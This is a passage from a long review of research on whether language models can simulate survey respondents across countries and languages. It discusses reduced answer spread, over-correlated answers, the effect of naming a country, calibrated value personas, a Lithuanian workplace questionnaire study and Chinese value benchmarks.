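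These correlations were 1.6 to 4.6 times as strong as in the human data. When the researchers compared two human samples in the same way, the ratio was between 0.98 and 1.08, so chance differences between samples can't explain the result. Newer models still have this problem. OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol, tested on one of the surveys in October 2026, had the highest ratio. However, it answered all of a persona's questions at once, which may have made its answers more consistent than those of the other models.

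### Why structure needs variation

Models' answers are often too strongly correlated and too similar to one another, and one of these problems can cause the other.

Suppose that religiosity explains 25% of the variation in people's answers to each of two questions, and that everything else affecting the two answers is unrelated. The correlation between the answers is then .25. Now suppose that a model is given only each person's religiosity and always predicts the average answer for people who are that religious, so equally religious people get the same predictions. These predictions have half the standard deviation of the human answers, because the square root of .25 is .5. The predictions for the two questions also have a correlation of 1, because both depend only on religiosity.

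In this example the model keeps half of the human spread, so its dispersion retention is .50. Ziaei (2026), in *The Limits of Simulated Societies*, measured the same ratio on 10,000 answers to six World Values Survey questions from respondents in 12 countries. For each answer, a model received a roughly 60-word description of the real respondent and predicted that person's answer. The description covered age, gender, country, religion, trust in others, community involvement and traditional or secular outlook. All prompts were in English. Ziaei calculated the ratio separately for each question in each country, so it reflects differences between individuals rather than between national averages.

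One series of models shows how the spread changes during training. The series starts with Meta's Llama 3.1 70B before any assistant training and continues through the stages that turned it into the assistant Tulu 3. The last row is for Tulu 3 after Ziaei trained it further on 100,000 answers to other questions from the survey. The Western countries are Australia, Germany, the Netherlands, the United Kingdom and the United States. The others are Bangladesh, Brazil, China, Ethiopia, Indonesia, Kenya and Nigeria.

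| Stage of training | Correct answers | Dispersion retention, all | Western countries | Other countries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before assistant training | 50.3% | 1.22 | 1.21 | 1.22 |
| After instruction tuning | 51.2% | 0.59 | 0.81 | 0.43 |
| After preference training | 49.7% | 0.64 | 0.86 | 0.49 |
| After training on survey answers | 57.9% | 0.50 | 0.76 | 0.33 |

Instruction tuning, in which a model learns from examples of good responses to requests, halved the spread of answers and barely improved accuracy. It also created a gap between Western and other countries. Training on survey answers produced the most accurate of the 16 models, but its answers had only 11% of the human spread for Nigeria, compared with 70–87% for the five Western countries. If Nigerians' answers to a question had a standard deviation of 2 points, the model's answers would have a standard deviation of about 0.2.

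Accuracy can increase as spread disappears because the most common answer is usually the safest guess. Giving everyone in a country its most common answer would be right 63.2% of the time, more often than any of the models, but would leave no variation. A model will also lose some spread when it has only a short description to go on. Ziaei estimated that the best possible guess from these descriptions would keep about 31% of the human spread on average. The model's answers for Nigeria, Ethiopia and Kenya kept less than this, so it failed to use differences that were present in the descriptions.

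The most extreme case was a question about whether a man is ever justified in beating his wife. The model trained on survey answers chose "never" for all 1,544 respondents who had answered it. In Kenya, the real average was 3.44 on a scale where 1 means never. Because the model's answers to this question don't vary, their correlation with answers to any other question can't be calculated.

Raising the temperature from the lowest setting to 1.0 changed only 3.7% of that model's predictions and raised its dispersion retention only from 0.50 to 0.51. Replacing a random 5% of its answers with those of a smaller model worked slightly better. Dispersion retention rose from 0.51 to 0.62 on the answers set aside for this test, but for Nigeria it rose from 0.13 to only 0.36.

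The loss of spread occurs in more than one model series. Seven other assistants with no extra training on the survey, including GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro, kept between 58% and 87% of the spread. The gap between Western and other countries nearly disappeared in Qwen 3.5 9B, so that gap also depends on the model.

Restoring the spread of answers would not be enough to restore their structure. Before assistant training, the model's answers varied more than people's did. That variation could reflect real disagreements between Nigerians or just random errors. Ziaei did not measure correlations between questions, so the results can't show whether the model's answers were related to each other the way people's are.

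### What naming a country changes

Researchers who want a model to answer like people from a particular country usually tell it the respondent's nationality. Wang (2026), in *Silicon sampling answers with country-level assumptions, not individual attitudes*, tested how much this information contributes to the answers, using 42 questions from the European Social Survey and 685 real respondents from each of 30 countries. Two small open models, Qwen 2.5 7B and Llama 3.1 8B, read a description of each respondent and answered in English.

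Wang checked whether the model ranked the 30 countries by average answer as the survey did, which gives one correlation per question. Wang also checked whether, within a country, the model gave higher answers for people who had given higher answers in the survey. The table shows Qwen's median correlations for country averages.

| Information in the description | Correlation with real country averages |
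|---|---|
| Age and gender | −.03 |
| Age, gender and country | .52 |
| Country only | .52 |
| Up to 20 details, including country | .44 |

Almost all of the agreement came from the country's name. Adding details such as education, income and political orientation did not consistently improve it. Within countries, the median correlation was at most .03 in all four combinations of model and prompt type. A simple statistical model using five demographic facts reached .21 on the same data, so the descriptions contained information that the language models failed to use.

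Wang concludes that the label works as a blanket assumption about everyone in a country. The model seems to give one set of answers for Finns and another for Bulgarians, and details about a particular Finn hardly change them. In a repeated run of Qwen, 95% of the variation within countries was random. A model like this could reproduce some correlations between national averages even if its answers showed almost no structure among the people of any one country.

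When Wang gave every respondent a wrong country label, however, the answers did not fit the named country much better than the real one. On questions whose scales ran in the expected direction, agreement with the real country fell from .40 with no label to .34 with the wrong one. Other details in the description may still have indicated where the person lived.

It is also unclear whether the label brings out knowledge or stereotypes, since either could produce agreement with national averages. The models did best on trust in institutions, which people often discuss when writing about a country, and poorly on questions such as how safe respondents feel after dark. Averages from neighbouring countries estimated the survey results more accurately than either language model did.

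How researchers present the answer scale can reverse the model's ranking of countries. On most questions, the model saw a range such as 1 to 5 with no explanation of the ends, and on some of these 1 meant strong agreement. For the statement that gay men and lesbians should be free to live as they wish, the correlation between Qwen's country averages and the real ones was −.82. Ten of the 11 questions with negative correlations had reversed scales, where a higher number meant less of what the question asked about. When Wang retested 22 questions with both ends of the scale described in words, the country label improved the ranking on most of the reversed questions instead of making it worse.

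Misreading the direction of one scale also distorts the measured structure, because it changes the sign of all that question's correlations, even if the model has learned the right associations. Libovický's prompts stated what the ends of the scale meant, so this mistake is less likely to explain those results.

### Correlations between group averages

Wang and Ziaei studied one question at a time. *Beyond Marginal Distributions* (Williams, Weeber and colleagues, 2026) examined correlations between World Values Survey questions, but across the averages of ten groups rather than across individuals. The groups included Germans, Americans, men, women, liberals and conservatives.

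Williams and colleagues compared two ways of making Microsoft's small Phi-3 model answer like each group. One was a persona prompt, and the other was OpinionGPT, a set of additions to the model that one of the researchers had earlier trained with two others on Reddit forums for particular groups, such as one where Germans answer questions. Each version gave 500 answers to each of 193 questions, in English. The researchers averaged each group's answers to each question, correlated the questions across the ten group averages, and checked how well these correlations matched the human ones. They left out 18 questions whose answers can't be ordered and so can't be averaged.

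| | Match with human correlations between questions | Match between broad topics |
|---|---|---|
| Persona prompt | .16 | .24 |
| Training on each group's text | .09 | −.02 |
| Two halves of the human sample | .999 | .997 |

Training on each group's text produced better distributions of answers to individual questions, but the persona prompt did slightly better on the correlations. Neither method came close to the human structure. The researchers suggest that training a separate addition to the model for each group may let the groups diverge, whereas prompting uses the same underlying model for every group.

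Each average came from up to 500 answers, and the match for the persona prompt stayed between .15 and .17 when the researchers resampled those answers, so the number of runs is only a minor concern here. But ten groups are very few for estimating a correlation, and replacing one group could change many of the results. The groups also overlap, since a person can be German, male and conservative. The study shows that the model got the relationships between these group averages wrong, but group averages can't show how opinions are related among individual Germans.

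### How a model changes the distances between countries

Average answers can also show which countries are similar, regardless of how answers to different questions are correlated. Vicario, Bilancini and Boncinelli (2026), in *Multilingual large language models and cultural diversity*, asked GPT-4o mini whether actions such as tax evasion, divorce and political violence can be justified. They used the original questions from the World Values Survey and the European Values Study in each country's survey languages, without naming the country. The model answered each question ten times per language, and the researchers averaged the answers. For countries with several survey languages, they weighted each language by its share of the human interviews.

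They then measured the distance between each pair of countries, once with the real averages and once with the model's. For example, if people in two countries rate the acceptability of divorce at 8 and 3 on average, but the model's answers in their languages are 8 and 6, the distance on that question shrinks from 5 to 2. They combined the questions by taking the square root of the mean squared difference.

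In the model's answers, Western countries were generally closer to the rest of the world than they are in reality. Distances within each of the two groups stayed about the same or grew slightly. The model therefore did not move all countries toward a single point. The effect also varied by subject:

- On cheating and bribery, the model condemned nearly everything in every language, so countries hardly differed.
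- On divorce, abortion, homosexuality and similar subjects, its answers stayed in a narrow range typical of Western countries.
- On political violence, countries differed more in the model's answers than in people's.

This is partial evidence for a Western-centred pattern in average levels. The answers changed with the language, and they matched local people's answers best in English-speaking and Western European countries. But prompting by language alone necessarily gives countries that share a language, such as Mexico and Argentina, nearly the same answers, whatever the model has learned about them. The results also come from a single older model. They describe only country averages, so they don't show whether opinions on divorce and abortion are related in the same way among people in each country.

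*Personalization, Personas, and Forecasting in Value Alignment* (2026) describes a test that distinguishes some of these cases. The test uses 101 questions, four models (GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and two others) and 13 pairs of language and country, including Spanish with Argentina, Colombia and Mexico. It concerns the distribution of answers in each country, not the correlations between answers.

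### Personas built from real values

Describing the values of particular people, rather than only naming their country, may keep a model from treating everyone there alike. In *Improving Cross-Cultural Survey Simulation with Calibrated Value Personas*, Abels, Fernandez Domingos and colleagues (2026) took real respondents' answers to the questions behind a well-known map of cultural values. One dimension of the map runs from traditional to secular values, and the other from a focus on survival to self-expression. The researchers turned each answer into a short description, combined each respondent's descriptions into a persona and asked a model to answer other questions as that person. To simulate Moldova, for example, they sampled Moldovan respondents, made a persona from each and averaged the predicted answers.

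In tests across ten countries with several families of models, including GPT 5.4, Gemma 4 and Qwen 3.5, value personas predicted national averages better in most cases than a country label or a demographic description did. The improvement was largest for countries usually less well represented in training data, such as Ghana. Adding nationality to the value personas made only a modest further difference, which suggests that the values already supplied much of the information that a nationality label provides.

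The answers still varied too little, so Abels and colleagues also calibrated them. Raising the temperature spreads probability over more answers, but it usually moves the average toward the middle of the scale as well. To prevent this, they changed the probability p of each answer r to

q ∝ p^(1/T) · exp(βr)

where T controls the spread and β is the value that keeps the average unchanged. An invented example with T = 2 shows the effect.

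| Method | Probability of answers 1 to 5 | Average | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 1%, 3%, 16%, 75%, 5% | 3.80 | 0.62 |
| Temperature only | 5.7%, 9.8%, 22.7%, 49.1%, 12.7% | 3.53 | 1.02 |
| Temperature with β = 0.29 | 2.6%, 6.1%, 18.7%, 54.0%, 18.6% | 3.80 | 0.90 |

The researchers chose T for each question using the human answers to the other questions. After calibration, the spread of the simulated answers was much closer to the spread of real people's answers. These are improvements in national averages and in the spread of answers to single questions. Abels and colleagues note that accurate averages don't imply accurate predictions for individuals, and they didn't test correlations between questions.

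Calibration could improve or damage those correlations. In the religiosity example, adding independent random variation to each guess would restore the human spread and the correlation of .25, but only because the other influences on the two answers were unrelated. In real people, something missing from a persona, such as a long illness or a strict upbringing, may affect many answers at once, and adjusting each question separately can't recreate the resulting correlations.

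Random variation also makes the simulated people inconsistent. Bang and colleagues compared several ways to make a persona's answers more varied, including a higher temperature, instructions to avoid stereotypes and longer life stories. These methods weakened the excessive correlations, but mainly by making the answers more random. When one of the models, Qwen3.8-27B, answered the same questions twice, its answers were only 33–59% as reliable as those of people who repeated the survey ten days later.

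Their alternative gives each simulated person lasting differences from others in the same party. The persona specifies the person's level of interest in politics, how important six broad values are to them, and their opinions on particular issues where they depart from the party's usual position. The researchers then adjusted the answers to match how often each party's supporters chose each answer in a separate half of the human sample. They compared methods at 90% of human reliability so that none could gain an advantage by answering at random. Their method had the smallest error in correlations in all six combinations of model and survey. In one combination, its error was 1.65, compared with 2.15 for the next-best method and 1.10 between two human samples.

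Bang and colleagues' method is the most direct attempt to repair the structure among individuals, but it would need changes to test a local value structure. They chose the importance of each value independently at random, so a persona who cares a lot about tradition is just as likely as anyone else to prize self-direction. In real populations, these two values tend to oppose each other, and the strength of other oppositions varies by country. Personas built from real respondents, like those of Abels and colleagues, would preserve the local combinations of values. But the researchers would then have supplied part of the structure, so a fair test would have to use correlations among questions the personas don't mention.

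## A Lithuanian workplace survey answered by 37 models

The strictest test of structure in a smaller language measures workplace attitudes, not values. In *Plausible but Not Valid*, Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė (2026) gave 37 models a Lithuanian questionnaire that 263 employees had already answered, then compared the models with the employees and with simple statistical methods that use no language model. The World Values Survey studies mostly lacked such controls, but a study of values could use them too.

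### The survey and the simulated employees

Šarkauskaitė collected the human answers for a master's thesis in March and April 2020. The survey's 68 items, in 12 subscales, cover work performance, attitudes to change at work, engagement with that change, and work engagement (being energetic, dedicated and absorbed in one's job). The engagement-with-change questions were written for the thesis. The rest are translated from international questionnaires, so, like the translated personality inventories, they can't reveal a specifically Lithuanian way of thinking about work.

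Each simulated employee was based on a real one. The full profile gave 11 facts, including the person's age, gender, education, position and sector, and how intense and personally relevant recent changes at work had been. The models never saw the real employees' answers. Each model answered all 68 items in Lithuanian for the same 100 people, so the researchers could calculate correlations across simulated people.

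The researchers also varied how much of the profile the models received. Compared with no profile, the full profile raised the models' similarity to people by 0.18 on average, on a scale from 0 to 1. Average similarity was 0.67 with only gender and age, fell to 0.61 when the prompt added position and education, and reached 0.70 with the full profile.

### A similarity score and its reference points

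The researchers examined six aspects of the answers and combined five of them into one score.

| Aspect | What it compares | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| Distributions | How often each item gets each answer | 25% |
| Correlations | The pattern of 2,278 correlations between items | 25% |
| Reliability | Cronbach's alpha for attitudes to change | 20% |
| Indirect effect | How strongly attitudes are linked to performance through engagement | 20% |
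| Group differences | Gaps between groups, such as managers and other employees | 10% |
| Factors | Tucker's congruence for each questionnaire | Reported separately |

Unlike self-correlation distance, the second part does not depend on the overall strength of the correlations, so a model whose correlations were all twice the human ones would get a perfect score on it.

The best model's score of 0.81 is hard to interpret without a comparison, so the table gives some reference points, all scored against the full sample of 263 people.

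| Source of the answers | Overall score | Distributions | Correlations |
|---|---|---|---|
| The same 100 people's real answers | 0.89 | 1.00 | 0.92 |
| Gaussian copula fitted to the other 163 people | 0.82 | 0.98 | 0.81 |
| Best model (MiniMax M3) | 0.81 | 0.71 | 0.76 |
| Random answers in the human proportions | 0.44 | 1.00 | 0.01 |

A Gaussian copula is a statistical model that reproduces how often people give each answer and how answers to different questions correlate, without using the wording of the questions. To fit one, a researcher converts every answer into a position on a bell curve and calculates the correlations between these positions. A computer then draws random positions with the same correlations and converts them back into answers, keeping the proportions in which people chose each answer to each question.

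This method did about as well as the best language model and better than the other 36. The copula had an advantage, because it starts from the answers of 163 Lithuanians, while the models had only profiles. Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė therefore built a copula that also used the profiles, and its score hardly changed. This shows that the profiles add little, but the copula still had the advantage of using real answers. The result mainly shows that a researcher who already has 163 local questionnaires gains little from a language model. The models have still learned something about how the items relate, since the best of them matched the human pattern of correlations at 0.81 without being given any answers.

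The human reference point is less reliable than it looks, because the full sample includes both the 100 people being imitated and the 163 people the copula is based on. This overlap favours both the 100 people and the copula. *Probable but Not Valid* (Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė, 2026), a follow-up with 47 models, scored everything against the 100 people alone. A second group of 100 real employees averaged 0.79, the copula 0.75 and the best model 0.84.

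Much of that model's lead came from the indirect effect, which varies so much between small samples that the two human groups matched at only 0.56 on it. On distributions, the second human group scored 0.99 and no model exceeded 0.90. The model therefore did not answer more like a Lithuanian than Lithuanians do. With 100 people, the overall score is enough to identify poor simulations, but not to tell whether a good one is as accurate as a real sample.

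In another test with a clearer result, the researchers trained classifiers to tell real completed questionnaires from simulated ones. The classifiers separated every model's answers from people's almost perfectly, but did no better than guessing on the copula's answers.

### How high congruence climbs by chance

The researchers extracted three factors from people's answers to each questionnaire and three from each model's answers. They paired the most similar factors and averaged Tucker's congruence across the pairs. Choosing the best pairs raises this average even when the two structures are unrelated. To measure this effect, they shuffled the items in the model's results, so that one item received another's loadings, and paired the factors again, repeating this 500 times for each model and questionnaire. A model passed if its real congruence was higher than about 95% of the shuffled ones.

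| Questionnaire | Average congruence | Average after shuffling | Models that passed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Work performance | .83 | .37 | 30 of 37 |
| Work engagement | .86 | .76 | 27 of 37 |
| Engagement with change | .80 | .71 | 20 of 37 |
| Attitudes to change | .77 | .73 | 16 of 37 |

For work performance, the other seven models had no usable factor solution, so every model with a usable solution passed. Work engagement had the highest average congruence, but ten models had congruence within the range expected by chance. One of them, Nvidia's Nemotron 3 Super, had a congruence of .856, which would normally count as fair similarity.

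Because congruence is high whenever most loadings are positive, shuffling changes it little in a questionnaire where all the items correlate with one another. Here are two invented questionnaires with four items each:

| | Item 1 | Item 2 | Item 3 | Item 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All items related: people | .8 | .7 | .6 | .5 |
| All items related: model | .5 | .6 | .7 | .8 |
| Two separate pairs: people | .8 | .7 | .1 | 0 |
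| Two separate pairs: model | 0 | .1 | .7 | .8 |

In both cases the model's loadings are in exactly the reverse order. For the first questionnaire, the products of the loadings add up to 1.64 and each set of squares to 1.74, so the congruence is .94. For the second, the sums are .14 and 1.14, so the congruence is only .12.

An ordinary correlation would show the reversal in the first case, but *On the psychometric properties and genomic etiology of the general factor* points out that correlations can understate similarity when the loadings cover a narrow range. If every loading is between .70 and .72, two samples have practically the same factor even if the tiny differences between loadings don't match from one to the other.

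Work engagement resembles the first invented questionnaire. *Brazil-Portugal Transcultural Adaptation of the UWES-9* cites a meta-analysis in which the three parts of work engagement correlated at .88 to .95. Researchers disagree about whether it has three factors. According to *Work Engagement among Rescue Workers*, a review of 21 studies found six that favoured three factors, six that favoured one, eight that found no difference and one that supported neither. The ten failures may therefore reflect the questionnaire as much as the models, because people's answers contain little three-factor structure to reproduce.

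The problem should be smaller for the value circle. Values lie on both sides of zero on an MDS map, so they don't all share a sign the way engagement items do. Rotation still creates some agreement, but the congruence of Pellert and colleagues' value map was clearly higher than what they got by rotating random numbers in the same way.

### Answers that fit together too well

Real employees used more of the answer scale than simulated ones. The standard deviation of each respondent's 68 answers averaged 1.19 points for people and 0.79 for the models. People chose the ends of the scale 27% of the time, and the models about 5%.

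The models' answers were also over-coherent, meaning that items correlated more strongly with each other than they did in people's answers. In the follow-up, the average correlation between items was .36 for the median model and .25 for the same 100 people. On a common test of whether two subscales measure different things, 4 of 12 pairs were too similar in people's answers, compared with about two-thirds of pairs in the models' answers.

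The item "I don't like changes" shows how this can happen. Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė had 31 models answer it 20 times for each of 30 people. The models relied heavily on how relevant each person had said recent changes were. The less relevant the changes, the more the simulated person disliked change, with an average correlation of −.72. Among real employees, the correlation was −.14. The models' answers barely correlated with the same people's real answers (.05). A model that relies this heavily on one fact for many items will make those items correlate too strongly, as in the example where religiosity determined every answer.

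The profiles contain very little information about individual answers. In the follow-up, a statistical model that used them predicted answers only 1% better than predictions based on how often other people gave each answer. Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė conclude that items correlate mainly because of differences between people that the profiles don't record. A language model can reproduce those correlations only by inventing such differences, and most models exaggerate them.

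When the researchers told six models to use the whole scale and vary as real people do, the spread within each person rose from 0.82 to 0.99, but their correlations matched the human ones slightly less well. Showing the models three real people's answers changed almost nothing. In 8 of 10 product lines, the newest release scored lower than the one in the original study, and OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol came last of the 47 models. Some of the largest drops came mostly from the unstable indirect effect.

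Over-coherence can also create relationships that people don't show. In the human data, employees with more positive attitudes to change were more engaged (.42), and among employees with the same attitudes, those who were more engaged reported better performance (.39). Multiplying these two coefficients gives an indirect effect of attitudes on performance of .16, compared with .42 for the median model.

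The researchers then examined seven other three-variable chains whose indirect effect in people was not distinguishable from zero. In the models' pooled answers, four of the seven had a clear effect. For example, the indirect effect of beliefs about change on task performance, through feelings about change, was .05 in people and .23 in the models.

"Invented" is a little strong for some of these effects. The pooled sample had 3,673 simulated people, large enough to detect effects that would be missed in a sample of 263 employees, although the researchers counted only effects above .10. One of the four human effects was .09, just below that limit. When the models were analysed separately, the typical model produced two such effects, not four.

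### The same employees in English

For 30 of the profiles, the models answered in both Lithuanian and English. The average answer to an item differed by 0.26 points between the languages, compared with 0.05 between two runs in the same language, so language had a real effect. Its size varied by model, with an average difference of 0.13 points for GPT-5.4 mini and 0.80 for one version of xAI's Grok 4.1 Fast. Single items could differ by much more, up to 2.1 points in Gemini 2.5 Pro.

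The items' average answers in the two languages correlated at .889. This correlation compares the order of priorities in each language. Comparing the structures would take many more than 30 simulated people.

Similar answers in two languages could be a sign of stability, because the English prompts still described employees in Lithuania, and a person's attitudes to work shouldn't change much with the language of the questionnaire. But a model would also give similar answers if it applied one English-based idea of an employee everywhere.

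No English-speaking people took part, so the experiment can't separate these explanations. If the item averages of British and Lithuanian employees correlated at .95, a model with a correlation of .889 would be changing its answers more than people do. If they correlated at .70, it would be changing them too little. This comparison applies when the model played a British employee in English and a Lithuanian one in Lithuanian. When it played a Lithuanian in both languages, the right comparison would be bilingual Lithuanians who had completed both versions.

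In a memory test, the models could rarely recite the Lithuanian items, with a success rate of at most 4.7%. But when asked for them, Zhipu's GLM 5.1 began listing work-performance items in English. It may have learned how the items relate to each other from English sources, though the test doesn't show that its survey answers came from them.

Work engagement might be a poor choice for finding a local structure, even with an English-speaking sample. *Work Engagement among Rescue Workers* cites several studies in which the engagement questionnaire worked the same way in different countries. Average levels of engagement would be more informative. Wilmar Schaufeli's *New publication on work engagement in Europe* describes a 2015 survey of 43,850 employees in 35 countries, in which engagement was highest in northwestern Europe and lowest in southern Europe and the Balkans.

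### What a values study would have to copy

A values study could use the same design: give a model the profiles of real Koreans, have it complete the PVQ-RR in Korean, and compare its answers with theirs. It would also need a copula fitted to Americans, a reference point the Lithuanian study lacks. That copula's score against Koreans would show how well a purely American structure fits them. A model that imposed an English-centred structure should score about the same as the copula, while one that had learned the local structure should score closer to a second Korean sample.

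The 49-group PVQ-RR data include both countries, but only 271 South Koreans. Splitting them in half would leave about 135 in each half. That is not many more than 100, the sample size at which the Lithuanian score did not separate the best models from people. The study would therefore need more South Koreans, or a measure that varies less between samples. It should also repeat the shuffling test and report how strong the correlations are as well as their pattern.

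Scoring mistakes can affect results as much as the choice of model. Thirteen of the Lithuanian items are worded in reverse, such as "I usually resist new ideas". Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė at first reversed people's answers to these items but not the models'. Correcting this raised every model's score and moved GPT-5.4 mini from first place to tenth. Personality questionnaires often contain reversed items too, and comparing the human and model averages on one of them is enough to catch the mistake.

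The human sample also limits what we can conclude from the Lithuanian results. Šarkauskaitė recruited the 263 respondents through personal and professional networks; 76% were women, and most were under 40. They answered during Lithuania's first COVID-19 lockdown, which may have made their attitudes to change unusually consistent. If so, the models' over-coherence on those items would be even greater when compared with people surveyed in ordinary times. Researchers could check how typical the group's work engagement was by comparing it with the results of *The Structure of work engagement* (2020), which tested the same 17 items on a separate sample of Lithuanian employees.

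## Tests built from local values and local writing

A translated questionnaire can measure only the values it asks about, so the PVQ-RR can't show whether filial piety is a separate value for Chinese people or for a model answering in Chinese. If their answers match, the model may seem to share a Chinese value structure only because the questionnaire limited both to the same 19 values. To get around this, some researchers have started from a list of values drawn up in the country itself, while others have let people and models write freely and then looked for values in the text.

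### Twelve official values

Xu and colleagues' study of Chinese social values is the most detailed test of the first kind. It covers 12 values on three levels: prosperity, democracy, civility and harmony for the nation; freedom, equality, justice and rule of law for society; and patriotism, dedication, integrity and friendliness for individuals. Xu and colleagues describe these as a value system rooted in Chinese culture. The 12 values are also the "core socialist values" that the Chinese government promotes. Wu, Shen and colleagues (2025) openly acknowledge this connection for their own benchmark in *C-VARC*.

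This nesting groups prosperity with harmony because both are goals for the nation. It isn't based on correlations across people, so it can change without new data. *Following the Whispers of Values* (Hu, Xu and colleagues, 2025), an earlier paper from the same research group, puts justice and rule of law on the national level, and civility and harmony on the societal one.

The official list contains only values to support, so it doesn't show which values conflict. Xu and colleagues needed opposing values to write dilemmas, and they took most of them from Schwartz. For each Chinese value, they first looked for one with the same meaning in Schwartz's survey. If there was none, they matched the Chinese value to a region of Schwartz's circle, based on its underlying motivation and whether its focus was personal or social. They then chose conflicting values from the opposite part of the circle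 and added some specific to China.

| Chinese value | Level | Match in Schwartz's theory |
|---|---|---|
| Prosperity | Nation | None |
| Democracy | Nation | Region: self-direction, stimulation, universalism |
| Civility | Nation | Region: tradition, conformity |
| Harmony | Nation | Region: tradition, universalism, benevolence |
| Freedom | Society | Single value: freedom (self-direction) |
| Equality | Society | Single value: equality (universalism) |
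| Justice | Society | Single value: social justice (universalism) |
| Rule of law | Society | Single value: social order (security) |
| Patriotism | Individual | Region: security, conformity |
| Dedication | Individual | Region: security, conformity, achievement |
| Integrity | Individual | Region: benevolence |
| Friendliness | Individual | Region: benevolence |

Prosperity has no match because it concerns a country's economic and military strength rather than a person's goals. Dedication covers security and achievement but not power, which lies between them on the circle. None of the 12 values matches power or hedonism, which appear in the dilemmas only as temptations.

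The two systems also make different predictions about freedom and rule of law. The official list puts them on the same level, but the mapping puts them on opposing sides of the circle, with freedom under openness to change and rule of law under conservation. Answers from Chinese people could show which arrangement fits better, but the mapping can't, because the researchers made it by comparing definitions. The test also takes most of its value conflicts from Schwartz, so it still relies on the imported theory it was meant to go beyond.

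### One dilemma from start to score

DeepSeek-V3.2 wrote each dilemma from a value, an opposite of that value and one of 200 newspaper topics for that value. One of the published dilemmas concerns freedom, whose listed opposites include authority, over-regulation and extreme collectivism. Two graduate students separately checked all 19,200 dilemmas and kept the 14,400 that both approved. Five others proofread the translations.

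In this dilemma, the model plays the governor of a mountainous county. New resorts would help the economy but could damage the landscape and wildlife habitats, and environmental groups want a complete ban. Supporting the resorts counts as upholding freedom, because local governments should be free to choose their own path. The prompt includes only this option. The model rates from 0 to 4 how closely the option resembles what it would choose as an AI assistant, and gives a reason.

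Mistral-7B rated the option 0 in Chinese, 2 in English, 3 in Japanese and 4 in Russian. Its reason in Chinese was that nature matters more than growth. That reason supports harmony, one of the 12 Chinese social values, which includes harmony between people and nature. Yet the 0 counts against freedom, another of the 12. The freedom in this option also belongs to a county government, whereas self-direction in Schwartz's theory concerns a person's own thoughts and actions.

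Some of the difference between languages may come from the answer scale. In the Japanese version, the labels for 2 and 3 share a phrase meaning "somewhat similar". The example is also extreme, and the researchers chose it because Mistral is especially sensitive to language.

### What the scores measure

Rating one option on its own is easier than choosing between two. When Qwen3-8B had to choose in Chinese, English, Japanese or Russian, it assigned a probability of only about 62% to the option that upheld the value, although its ratings averaged about 90 out of 100.

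The choices give something like a priority order. Justice had the most support in all four languages (69–71%), while freedom and democracy had the least (55–58%). The 12 averages in Chinese correlate at about .95 to .98 with those in the other three languages, so the order hardly depends on the language. (The table with these figures labels them as ratings, but they match the choice probabilities in the text.)

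This looks like one fixed order for every language, but it could also come from the dilemmas, because each value has its own and some temptations are easier to resist than others. Justice is tested against bribery and nepotism, which few people would defend, while rule of law is tested against innovation and personal achievement. The 12 values are also rarely tested against each other. The main exception is freedom, which is listed as a temptation against both patriotism and rule of law.

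Wu and colleagues avoid part of this problem. They collected 257,609 short rules of behaviour, sorted them under the same 12 values and 50 narrower ones, and used a program to find 80,901 pairs of rules that conflict. A model then wrote dilemmas in which following one rule means breaking the other. In 65% of the dilemmas they tested, the 17 models did not all make the same choice. But no people have answered these dilemmas, so there is no Chinese priority order to compare the models with.

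Xu and colleagues also tested whether they could use the internal direction for each value to distinguish an option that upholds that value from one that doesn't. Accuracy on new dilemmas was 84%, ranging from 75% for the hardest value to 92% for the easiest, compared with 50% for guessing. Steering along these directions raised ratings by an average of 5.9 points across four models and four languages. The gain was 19.9 points for Mistral in Chinese, where its ratings had been lowest, but averaged only 1.3 for Qwen2.5-32B.

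So the models can recognize these values, and researchers can strengthen them, but finding out how the values relate to one another would require comparing the 12 directions with each other in each language. Hu and colleagues came closer to this by looking for neurons, the individual units of a model, that respond mainly to one value. In Mistral, the neurons for justice and rule of law overlapped heavily in both English and Chinese, and the overall pattern of overlap was similar in the two languages. This suggests that the two languages share a structure inside the model, but without human data that structure can't be called American or Chinese.

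### Where the model comes from

*Made-in China, Thinking in America* tested whether Chinese companies' models reproduce Chinese priorities better than American companies' models do. It used ten models from each country, including GPT-4.1, Claude Opus 4, DeepSeek-V3 and Qwen3-235B. Each model answered in English and in Chinese, as an American, as a Chinese person and without a persona. The researchers averaged its answers over 20 runs of each questionnaire per condition.

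One questionnaire has 36 statements about six moral concerns, such as care, loyalty and purity. The other has 19 World Values Survey questions about whether actions such as divorce or euthanasia can be justified. The researchers rescaled each person's and each model's answers to the same average and spread, then measured how similar the profiles were. After this adjustment, their measure equals an ordinary correlation across the questions, so it compares only the relative importance of items.

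| Effect on similarity to people | Moral questionnaire | World Values Survey |
|---|---|---|
| Americans instead of Chinese people | +.18 | +.30 |
| Prompt in the people's language | +.02 | +.04 |
| Persona of the people's nationality | +.01 | +.04 |
| Model from the people's country | under +.01 | +.01 |

All 20 models resembled Americans more than Chinese people. The first row comes from models without a persona and compares each group of people with answers in its own language, so the gap remains even when the models answer in Chinese. On the moral questionnaire, care was the only concern whose removal narrowed the gap, by about a third. Americans and models rated it very highly, while Chinese people rated it about average. On the survey, the questions that widened the gap most were about homosexuality, casual sex, corporal punishment and claiming benefits one isn't entitled to.

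On the moral questionnaire, even the average Chinese profile was slightly more similar to individual Americans than to individual Chinese people, perhaps because the Chinese respondents agreed less with one another. This explains part of the models' gap. Every model had a larger gap than the average Chinese profile did, so the models do lean toward Americans, but by less than .18.

The survey questions also left out politics, where a model's origin may matter most, partly because Chinese respondents had not been asked some of the political questions. Wu and colleagues tested models on 170 scenarios covering six sensitive themes. Each scenario offered one option based on their Chinese rules and another based on a rule from an English-language collection. On politics, three Chinese models chose the Chinese option 80–86% of the time, and four American models chose it 25–47% of the time. On surrogacy,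 the ranges were 79–99% for the Chinese models and 53–66% for the American ones. On drugs and suicide, nearly all the models usually chose the Chinese option. There were few scenarios, and one of the Chinese models had written them, but the differences on politics are large enough to take seriously. The Chinese government requires companies to build socialist values into their models, which could explain the pattern.

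*Cultural Value Alignment in Large Language Models* (Segerer, 2025) compared the Schwartz value priorities of ChatGPT 4o, Gemini 2.0 and DeepSeek R1 using the 40-item questionnaire. All three favoured self-transcendence. DeepSeek rated self-enhancement lower than the other two, which Segerer links to Chinese collectivism. That explanation would also predict a higher rating for self-transcendence, but DeepSeek's rating was not significantly higher.

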